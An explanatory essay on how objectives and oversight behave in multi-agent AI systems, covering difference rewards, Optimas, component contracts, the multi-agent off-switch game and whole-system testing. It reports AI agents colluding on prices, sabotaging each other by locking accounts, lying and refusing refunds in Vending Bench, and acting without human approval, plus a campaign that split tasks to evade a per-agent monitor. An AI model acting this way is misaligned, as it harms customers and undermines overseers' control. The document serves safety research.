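The result is 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure captures how unlikely the mouse's results would be by accident, whether they are good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign when the results are bad. A goal that values all outcomes equally fits any behaviour, but it scores 0 because it predicts no better than a coin flip.

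The calculation can use decisions from more than one individual. An investigator could treat the outputs of both firms, or the prices of a whole market, as one set of decisions and ask which goal predicts them best.

The answer would depend heavily on the outcomes the investigator chose. Any system that acts predictably gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. The rival description of the two firms has this problem. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the system's own actions out of the goal. But the score may be misleadingly low if the investigator fails to measure what the system is directed at.

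One of their experiments shows that the best-fitting goal need not be the one behind the behaviour. They computed the best behaviour for an agent that had to cross a small grid to a target area while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the agent's score for the real goal fell, because more ways of behaving would have reached the target. The score stayed high when they let a program search for the best-fitting goal, because the program found a narrower one, which was to reach the nearest squares of the target. The agent favoured those squares only because they were on the shortest route.

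The measure has other limits. An investigator must be able to run different behaviours in the system's environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. The measure also describes a system only under the observed conditions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing those conditions might distinguish real goals from ones that happened to fit the observed behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

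### Agents that agreed on a minimum price

Anthropic's experiments on groups of AI agents included job queues, shared code and a market. In the market, between three and eight agents sold the same product, which cost each of them 10 wholesale. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit.

In the textbook version of this game, which economists call Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller. Suppose three sellers charge 15 and share 90 customers a round. Each earns 30 × 5 = 150. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 gets all 90 customers and earns 449.10, so the others must follow, and the price falls to nearly 10.

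When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct means of communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using the public list of offers.

Nobody told these agents to protect the group's profits, but those with a private channel discussed their common interest and made a plan to serve it. Any goal they had as a group was therefore one that its members had stated. This differs from the case of the two firms that climb *F*, because those firms need not know that *F* exists.

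The agents may not have needed a group goal. In the textbook example, a seller that undercuts earns 449.10 once and then little or nothing, because its rivals cut their prices too. A seller that keeps to the agreed price for three rounds earns 450. With eight sellers, it takes eight rounds for keeping to the agreed price to earn more than undercutting. An agent pursuing only its own profit therefore has good reason to propose a minimum price and keep to it if enough rounds remain.

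The hypothesis that each agent maximises its own profit over the whole game and the hypothesis that the group maximises joint profit both predict the agreement. Comparing their predictive value can't distinguish them until somebody creates conditions in which their predictions differ. Anthropic could lower one agent's wholesale price from 10 to 8. Joint profit would then be highest if that agent made all the sales, so agents with a group goal would let it do so, while selfish agents would demand a share. Anthropic could also announce the last round in advance. Selfish agents would then have a reason to undercut in that round, since nobody could retaliate.

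The result without a private channel is harder to interpret. Fierce competition also leads to equal prices, just above cost, so matching prices alone are not a sign of collusion. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but doesn't report how high the prices were, how many runs there were, or what happened when something disturbed an agreement.

Another of its experiments suggests that the agents had no general tendency to act for the group. The agents could talk to one another while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. The same kind of agent seems able to protect the common interest in one game and harm it in another, which fits the view that the result depended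 more on the game than on any shared goal.

### Critch on processes that outlast their members

Some researchers think that asking whether a group is an agent distracts from the danger. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to finish no matter which agents carry out the steps. Its everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may take the lead, but the group still arrives.

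Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains that such processes are easier to understand from the roles in them, such as producer and consumer, than from the particular agents in those roles. For instance, someone predicting what a market will do would ask whether it has monopolies, unions or effective regulators before asking about any one firm.

Critch's main example is a story he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates their managers' work. Those that hold back fall behind, so nearly all of them automate, and they begin to trade mostly with one another. For a long time people enjoy cheap goods. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and by then nobody can stop them. The story ends the same way in a second version, where engineers' jobs disappear before managers' jobs,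 and in a third, where the banks automate themselves instead of falling behind.

In Critch's view, a control loop keeps the process on course, and here the loop is competitive pressure to produce. Suppose the first of the two firms limits itself to 3 units, the output that would be best for both if firm 2 did the same. Firm 2 responds with 4.5 units and earns 20.25, while firm 1 earns 13.5. If investors move their money to the more profitable firm, restraint disappears from the market even though no one decided against it.

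This kind of selection can also change what the market maximises. If each firm copies whichever firm earned more, instead of calculating its own best output, production keeps growing. Both firms sell at the same price, so the larger one earns more as long as there is a margin. Growth stops only at *Q* = 12, where the margin is zero and welfare is highest. Each firm still cares only about profit, but together they now maximise welfare instead of *F*. An as-if objective therefore depends on how the components adjust as well as on what they are, and a designer who changes how they learn may change it unintentionally.

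Critch declines to call his processes agents, because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it is worth. He also says that not all of them are bad. He argues that if a process would continue with other companies or software, fixing or shutting down one of them won't stop it, and changing the conditions of competition may be easier. He regards this as a complement to making each system safe, and thinks both are probably necessary.

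### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the parts in Critch's story cannot really be serving their owners. Each automated company could serve its shareholders far better than it does, and its software is capable of recognising this. If the software carries on anyway, it is misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the scenario is dangerous only to that extent. An automated chief executive acting for the shareholders would explain the situation to the board and seek an agreement with other companies before the farmland ran out.

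Christiano accepts that competition forces companies to produce and invest a great deal. But this doesn't determine what their owners do with the proceeds, and he thinks a company could remain responsive to its owners while losing very little competitiveness.

Critch answered that the damage comes from failed bargaining. At first the board meets its automated executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. Every board does the same and wishes the others would stop, but none can make the others agree, and antitrust law may even forbid them to try. The executive has done what the board asked at every stage. Christiano considers it a textbook case of misalignment when an executive keeps the board content with each decision while moving further and further from what the board wants.

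Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned", which Christiano uses for systems that are very close to what their owners want and Critch uses for a matter of degree. But they also disagree about how much time and money corrections will take, which could be measured. The meetings with the board are corrections of the kind that limit drift in a chain, where even weak ones can be enough. If companies can keep making them with little time and money, Christiano is probably right. If checking the decisions of fast and capable software takes so long that a company with any checks loses its customers, Critch's story becomes more plausible.

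An Anthropic experiment gives a little evidence on whether capable agents notice a conflict and try to end it. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the job of converting the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work, for example by locking the others' accounts. In most of the 120 runs per model with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after one agent had locked the others out and then relented. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

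The record of Mythos 5 supports Christiano, since its agents recognised a situation that none of their users would have wanted and negotiated a way out. The pricing agents also support him, since they saw a price war coming and avoided it, but their agreement came at the expense of the customers, who had no agent negotiating for them. The saboteurs could also see the damage on a single computer within hours, whereas in Critch's story it builds up over years, across thousands of companies, while most people are getting richer.

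### Bounded services and gradual loss of influence

Eric Drexler disputes that a large system of capable parts is likely to become an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pictures advanced AI as a wide range of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. One service might design a circuit and another test it. He argues that together such services could do everything one would ask of a superintelligent machine without forming a single agent with long-term goals of its own. He also points out that a group of rational agents need not maximise any utility function.

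The answering agent and the detector, which chase each other in circles, are a simple case of what Drexler has in mind. The two firms are a counterexample to any stronger claim, because they maximise *F* even though each only picks one number. An as-if objective can therefore arise even when components have limited tasks, but those limits restrict what it can lead to. The two firms can raise *F* only by changing their outputs. They can't invent a new way to raise it, hide what they are doing or prepare for an attempt to stop them, which are the abilities people usually fear in an agent.

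Drexler's argument is reassuring only to the extent that the services stay within their bounds. The pricing agents had a narrow task, but once they had a private channel they used it to make a joint plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had only their own test tasks, but they built a channel. A designer who relies on the argument would therefore need to control how the services communicate as well as what each is for.

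*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes an argument that does not assume an agent at any level. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do more of this work, that dependence weakens, and formal means of control such as elections may weaken with it. Each replacement can be a sensible decision for the person who makes it. The changes also reinforce one another, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws.

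A competitive market shows how this could happen without any firm changing its aims. The market maximises welfare as measured by what buyers are willing and able to pay. If people lost most of their income to the owners of machines, or to automated companies that bought from one another, the market would still maximise this measure just as well, but the measure would hardly reflect most people's needs.

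Kulveit and co-authors would therefore not be satisfied if every AI system faithfully served its owner, because many people might own nothing that the economy still needed. Christiano's question applies to their argument too, since those people, advised by capable AI systems, would have good reason to notice and object before it was too late. The disagreement is about whether they would still have the power to change the outcome.

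## Keeping local objectives tied to the overall goal

The owner of a single system has more control than the citizens of a changing economy, because the owner chooses the score each component optimises. The owner can design scores that rise only when the whole system does better, limit how hard each component optimises, set the terms on which components cooperate, and test the components together.

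### Paying each component for the difference it makes

The simplest such score is the global measure itself. If every component receives it, none can gain at the expense of the whole. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* calls this arrangement a team game. Its weakness is that the other components' changes obscure the effect of each component's own. Suppose one component finds a change that raises the global measure by 1 point, while 100 others are experimenting too, each randomly moving the measure up or down by about 1 point. Together they add noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the component must average about 400 trials to reduce the noise to half a point.

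Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, asked how to choose payoffs for many separate programs so that together they score well on a given global measure. This line of work looks for payoffs that are both "factored" and "learnable". A payoff is factored if the whole system benefits whenever the payoff rises (*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*), which is the same as local–global alignment. It is learnable if agents can readily see how their behaviour affects it (Tumer and Agogino, 2002, *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*).

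A *difference reward* pays each component the global measure minus what the measure would have been without that component:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z* without *i*)

Here *z* stands for the actions of all the components. In the second term, a fixed default, such as doing nothing, replaces component *i*'s action. Since this term doesn't depend on that action, any change in the action changes *D*ᵢ and *G* by the same amount. The global measure therefore has the same role as *F* did for the two firms, and the composite's as-if objective is the one its designers chose.

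For example, suppose three answering agents look up records in one database. Together they make *Q* lookups a second, and each lookup is worth 12 − *Q* points because the database slows down under load. The global measure is *Q*(12 − *Q*), which is highest when *Q* is 6. If the company scores each agent on the value of its own lookups, each settles at 3 lookups a second, so the total is 9 instead of 6.

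| Lookups by agents 1, 2 and 3 | Global measure | Agent 1's own lookups | Agent 1's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 36 | 12 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 9 | −9 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

When agent 1 goes from two lookups to four, the value of its own lookups rises by 4 points, but the global measure and the agent's difference reward both fall by 4. When every agent makes three lookups, each agent's difference reward is −9, because removing any one agent would raise the global measure by 9 points.

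The subtraction also reduces noise. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that it removes some of the effect of the other components' activity and leaves the component's own effect. If the components don't interact, it removes all the noise from the others. The choice of default affects how much noise remains but not the alignment. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a component learns better when the default is its average action, but that average takes more work to compute than a fixed default.

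Difference rewards address the problem of components gaining at one another's expense, as when they compete for bandwidth. However, they align the moves each component makes on its own, not moves that several make at once. If three agents each make 3 lookups, each does best by stopping, but if all three stop together, the global measure drops to 0. Each agent would then do best with 6 lookups, and if all three choose that, the total is 18 and the measure is −108. To avoid this, the agents have to take turns or move in small steps.

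The difference reward can also mislead a company that reads it as a measure of each agent's worth. If two agents find the same fault, each has a difference reward of zero, because the other would have found it anyway. A company that switched off every agent with a reward of zero would lose both and could then miss the fault.

The main obstacle is calculating the second term. In the database example this takes one line of arithmetic, but a real system has to run again for each component it scores, with that component removed. If an action has effects over time, the rerun has to cover the whole period. In *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, Wolpert calls this "an often expensive calculation" and changes what goes into each agent's utility function to avoid it. The software company can't rerun a month of helpdesk work with the same customers, so it would need a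 simulation of them, which would be another proxy.

A judge can instead estimate what each agent contributed, which takes fewer resources than rerunning the system. Anderson warns that rewarding agents for their apparent contributions encourages them to do less work, claim credit for others' work and hide their own so that nobody else can take credit for it. An estimate from reruns is harder to manipulate because it depends on what happens to the system when the agent is absent.

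### Local rewards learned from whole runs

*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict how a component's output will affect the global measure. It tunes systems that combine language models with components such as search tools, and can adjust prompts, numerical settings, the choice of model and the models themselves.

Each component gets its own local reward *r*, which should satisfy the following condition for any input *x* and any two possible outputs *y*⁺ and *y*⁻:

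if *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) ≥ *r*(*x*, *y*⁻), then E[*R* | *y*⁺] ≥ E[*R* | *y*⁻]

*R* is the global measure, and the expectation averages over the varying behaviour of the components further down the chain. So whichever output the local reward prefers should also be at least as good for the whole system. To teach a local reward this, Optimas makes pairs of outputs as follows:

1. It runs the system as far as the component in question.
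2. It has the component produce two different outputs from the same input.
3. It runs the downstream components several times on each output and averages the resulting global measure.
4. It labels the output with the higher average as the preferred one.

The local reward learns from these pairs much as a reward model learns from human comparisons. Once trained, it can score new outputs without running the rest of the system.

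These rewards become outdated as other components change. Suppose a search component learned to return only two documents because the component that reads them performed worse when given more. If a better reader replaces that component, the search component's reward still favours short lists, although longer ones would now help. A change can also affect downstream components, which start to receive inputs unlike those in their rewards' training data. Optimas therefore updates the rewards with a small batch of new pairs after each change and mixes in some older pairs to keep the training stable. This addresses proxies that fail because their surroundings have changed, provided the updates keep up with the changes.

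Optimas also tests each change on a small set of cases and keeps it only if the global measure improves. This check matters because the learned rewards are often wrong. On pairs of outputs kept out of training, they scored the better output higher 78% of the time on average, from 65% on medical questions to 91% on writing code. GPT-4o, given 20 examples to learn from, did no better than chance.

A small test set can make useless changes look like improvements, however. If the system answers half of 100 test questions correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A designer who tried 20 changes that made no difference and kept the one that scored highest would see an apparent gain of about 9 points, assuming the measurement errors were independent.

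Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems and report an average improvement of 11.92% over the best alternative. The gains ranged from 1.8% on medical questions to 22.1% on searching a biomedical database, and Optimas used about as many system runs as two of the main rival methods. But two of the five comparisons don't use the highest alternative score in the paper's results. The 14.3% gain reported for product recommendations is over the untuned system, although another method scored slightly higher than that system. The 9.0% gain for writing code is over a method that scored below the untuned system. Compared with the highest alternative in every task, Optimas still came first in all five, with an average gain of about 10.6%.

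Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the process settles at a point that no change to a single component can improve, though this point may be far from the best. Suppose a search component and a reading component both work in English, and the system answers 60% of questions correctly. It would answer 70% if both worked in German but only 10% if they used different languages. Switching just one component to German would lower accuracy to 10%, so the acceptance rule rejects the change. Difference rewards have the same limitation.

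The method assumes that outputs never return to an earlier component. The helpdesk violates this assumption because its replies become next month's training data. A local reward based on this month's global measure would not include the replies' effect on next month's router.

### The global measure is still a proxy

Difference rewards and learned local rewards tie components to the global measure rather than to the goal itself. Wu and colleagues' results include a mild example from one of the five systems, where the global measure was the F1 score. This score compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer, so it penalises extra words. The local reward learned for one component gave short outputs higher scores, and the tuned instructions ended up limiting output length. Wu and colleagues reasonably present this as a sign that the rewards are interpretable. But if users needed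 explanations with their answers, every component that optimised for the global measure would help to remove those explanations.

The same could happen at the helpdesk if the company chose the number of tickets marked resolved as its global measure. With well-aligned local rewards, the router would send hard tickets wherever customers gave up soonest, and the answering agent would learn which replies made them give up. All the components would then be optimising for wearing customers down, which had previously been a by-product of pursuing other scores.

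Better coordination between components can make over-optimisation start sooner. A method that needs half as many runs to raise the global measure also needs half as many to reach the point where the goal starts to fall. Aligning local objectives with the global measure is therefore most useful when the designer also checks the goal by some other means and stops optimising when the measure and the goal diverge.

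### Limiting the pressure at each link

A designer who doubts the proxies can have every component optimise less. A component in training can stop early, and one that picks the best of several drafts can choose from fewer.

The second kind of limit gives a guarantee, because choosing the best of *N* drafts makes any particular draft at most *N* times as likely as it was without selection, however bad the scoring program is. These factors multiply along a chain. Suppose a harmful reply needs an unusual draft from each of five agents and would occur once in a million runs without selection. With ten drafts per agent, selection could make it up to 100,000 times as common, or one run in ten. With two drafts per agent, the factor is at most 32, or about one run in 31,000.

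The limit also reduces the benefit. In the earlier example with thin-tailed errors, comparing two drafts instead of ten would lower the expected gain in helpfulness from 1.09 to 0.40. So the limit makes most sense where an error would do serious harm or where nobody has checked the proxy under heavy optimisation pressure.

Components that share a threshold, like the ten that each pushed by 1.5, can't work out these limits for themselves, so the designer has to set them and revise them whenever a component joins.

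### Contracts between components

Computer scientists use *assume–guarantee reasoning* to check a large program one part at a time. Each part has a contract that sets out what it may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee as long as the assumption holds. The whole is sound if the guarantees of some parts cover the assumptions of the others. For the helpdesk, the contracts might look like this:

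| Component | May assume | Must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Engineers can take 50 tickets a day | At most 5% of the tickets it sends to the answering agent are hard |
| Answering agent | At most 5% of its tickets are hard | At least 90% of the problems it closes are still solved a week later |
| Retraining job | At least 90% of the tickets it learns from were really solved | The new router and answering agent keep their guarantees on test tickets |

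Contracts are a remedy for components that spoil the conditions others depend on. If the router began to send a fifth of the customers with hard tickets to the answering agent, and those customers made up more than 5% of the agent's work, the company would see a broken guarantee in the first month, even while the queue shrank and the ratings rose. A contract would also have helped with the program that overestimated every ticket by two days. If the contract had recorded the extra days, anyone correcting the estimates would have known to change the router's limit too.

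The table contains a circular dependency: the retraining job relies on the answering agent's guarantee, which holds only if the retraining job works properly. If both fail, neither has broken its contract, because each one's assumption was false. The usual solution is to make each component's guarantee for this month depend only on what the others did last month, and to have the company check the first month directly.

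Contracts for conventional programs can be exact, but those for language models can usually specify only how often a guarantee holds. If five components each meet their guarantee in 99% of runs, all five may meet it together in only 95%. Someone also has to decide which tickets are hard. If a program decides, its classification is a new proxy, and a router optimised against it will learn which hard tickets the program classifies as easy. Contracts also leave any requirement they omit unprotected, just as scores do.

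A fixed form for messages between agents works as a simple contract. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give the example of a contractor who asks a company's assistant for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes an accurate plain-text summary to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books business class from the wrong airport. A form with empty fields for the departure airport and cabin class would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

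Forms help prevent information from being lost, but they can't ensure that what an agent enters is right. In the *EAIR* study, agents dropped the manager's doubts. A field for uncertainty would have forced them to enter something, but they could still have entered too much confidence.

### Agents that wait alone and act together

A guarantee that assumes a component works alone can fail when the component works with others. AI researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group.

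They start from a single agent that can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The agent believes the action is worth μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ. The human knows the real value but sometimes makes the wrong choice, and more often when a parameter β is large. If the agent's belief follows a normal distribution, it prefers to wait, or is indifferent, when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

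An agent therefore waits when it is unsure about the action and trusts the human's judgement enough.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop both. Campaign 1 is worth *u*₁ alone, and campaign 2 is worth *u*₂ alone. If both run, they share a budget and are worth 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ together. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other to be worth −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The limit is then 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other were switched off.

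With both agents switched on, waiting is no longer stable. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching its campaign and 0.39 from waiting, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from launching too and 0.03 from waiting. Both launching without asking is the only outcome that neither agent would change on its own, because if either waited, the manager might run only the other's campaign. Agent 1 expects −0.10 from this outcome and agent 2 expects 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

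The same formula explains the change, with the agent's marginal contribution in place of the value of its action. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's campaign adds

0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂ = 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂)

This is agent 1's difference reward with "off" as the default. Agent 1 expects a reward of 0.384 with a variance of 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16, so agent 1 acts. Sharing the budget has made the outcome less uncertain, so agent 1 has less reason to ask.

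If the values of the two actions add up, the other agent's part cancels out. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group of any size is then corrigible exactly when each of its members is. But a small departure from additivity can break this equivalence. If running both campaigns brought a bonus of 0.15, an agent that valued its own campaign at 0.40 would contribute 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5.

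The agents in this model have no conflicting interests, because they and the manager all receive the same real payoff. Better local rewards would therefore not solve the problem, which comes from the agents' different beliefs and the manager's mistakes. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting could only add good options, and neither agent could expect to lose by it. In the advertising example, both agents launching is no longer a stable outcome once β falls below 0.625, because agent 2 would then rather wait.

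The result shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does. The agents decide at the same moment, can't communicate, don't revise their beliefs and know what the other believes. They were also barely corrigible to begin with, since each preferred waiting alone by only 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining two actions, but leave those results to a longer version of the paper.

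An earlier version of the paper has an example in which interests do conflict. Two countries' cyber-defence systems each get 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. A system that waits while the other acts gets 2. Agrawal and colleagues point out that both waiting and both acting are stable, so the two systems may act even though each would prefer to wait, because each expects the other to act.

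### Testing the system as a whole

Agrawal and colleagues' definition of individual corrigibility matches a common way of testing, in which a developer examines one agent with the others switched off. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the system instead of its components, with all the agents arranged as they will be in use. They wrote their report at the Gradient Institute for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026. The report offers possible controls without prescribing any, and doesn't commit the government to anything.

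They suggest starting in a sealed environment with few agents and few permitted actions, then making the test gradually more realistic. Testers should also introduce faults on purpose, such as a missing agent, a corrupted message or contradictory outputs from two tools, and see whether the system stops the fault from spreading, recovers from it or makes it worse.

Introducing faults is a good way to test how errors spread, but proxy drift can develop when nothing is broken. To look for drift, testers have to let the optimisation run. For the helpdesk, that would mean several rounds of retraining in the test environment, then checking a measure that no component had been tuned to. For example, the company could ask simulated customers whether their problem was gone, then compare the answers with a telephone survey of real customers.

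Such a measure stays independent only while nobody optimises it. If the company compares 20 versions of the helpdesk and keeps the one with the best survey result, it is optimising the survey result. Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep safety monitors' scores out of any training signal, so that agents have no incentive to evade the monitors. Anderson doubts that adding another language model as a grader will solve the problem, because a model can still earn a high reward by misbehaving more subtly.

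Whole-system tests need many runs, because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents and the same starting point can lead to different results. Even then, the tests may not predict what happens in use. Reid and colleagues describe a wide gap between today's simplified simulations and real deployments. Testers also need to repeat the tests after each change of model, since a newer model narrowed the ethics gap in Shen and colleagues' AI organisations but did not close it in every task.

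According to Anderson, the reports that developers publish with new models contained only two tests of this kind as of August 2026. One was a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. He also describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that used Claude for espionage in 2025. The group divided its campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate agents. A monitor that reads one agent's work at a time can easily miss an attack like this, because the harm comes from combining the tasks.

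### Swapping components to find the cause

When a test reveals a failure, the designer has to find the cause. Reid and colleagues list three reasons this can be hard. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but not show which step was decisive, or there may have been no decisive step because many reasonable actions did harm together. They describe the first two as problems that better record-keeping would solve. But even a perfect record shows only what happened, and finding the decisive step requires knowing what would have happened if that step had been different.

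The evidence is mixed on how far one agent can be held responsible for a failure. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a system with separate agents to plan, carry out and criticise the work. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the early errors, so it makes sense to blame the planner in that case. But they also cite research in which about a third of failures came from poor coordination between agents. If one agent leaves out a detail and another guesses it instead of asking, choosing which one to blame is partly arbitrary.

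Replacing components one at a time gives more direct evidence. Suppose the share of customers whose problem is really gone falls from 80% to 60% after the company updates both the router and the answering agent. The company then tests all four combinations:

| Router | Answering agent | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 80% |
| New | Old | 78% |
| Old | New | 79% |
| New | New | 60% |

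The new router alone causes a drop of 2 percentage points, and the new answering agent alone causes a drop of 1. Together they cause a drop of 20, so 17 points come from the combination. Going back to either old component would fix most of the problem, but that doesn't mean the other new component played no part in it.

This takes more testing when the effect is smaller. The company would need about 40 answers for each combination for the 20-point fall to be twice its standard error, and about 3,300 for the 2-point fall.

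Each added component doubles the number of combinations, so ten components have 1,024. Testing only single components and pairs reduces this to 56, including the original system, but can miss failures that need more components. These tests would not reveal the failure caused by the ten components that together pass a threshold. Removing any two components from the broken system would fix it, so all 45 pairs would appear equally responsible.

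Developers can apply the same approach to training. Anderson reports that Claude models in Vending Bench Arena lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic suspected that this behaviour came from training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8. That is fairly strong evidence that the training was the cause, though it doesn't show which kind was responsible.

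### Systems with more than one owner

All these remedies assume that somebody can rerun the system, change its scores and swap its parts. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how far this is true: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Any one organisation has fewer controls available in each situation than in the one before.

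A company can move between these situations without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers gains an agent its owner doesn't govern as soon as a customer sends one. At the helpdesk, a customer's agent might write the tickets, try the advice and give the star ratings. The company could still test its own components against simulations of customers' agents, but it couldn't inspect the real ones or change what they optimise.

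An organisation could still agree on contracts with other organisations, such as a common form for tickets or a rule that an agent must disclose who it acts for. Each side would have to trust or verify the other's guarantees. Difference rewards would be harder to share because the organisations would first have to agree on a global measure, which is difficult when a supplier and its customer may want opposite things from the same negotiation.
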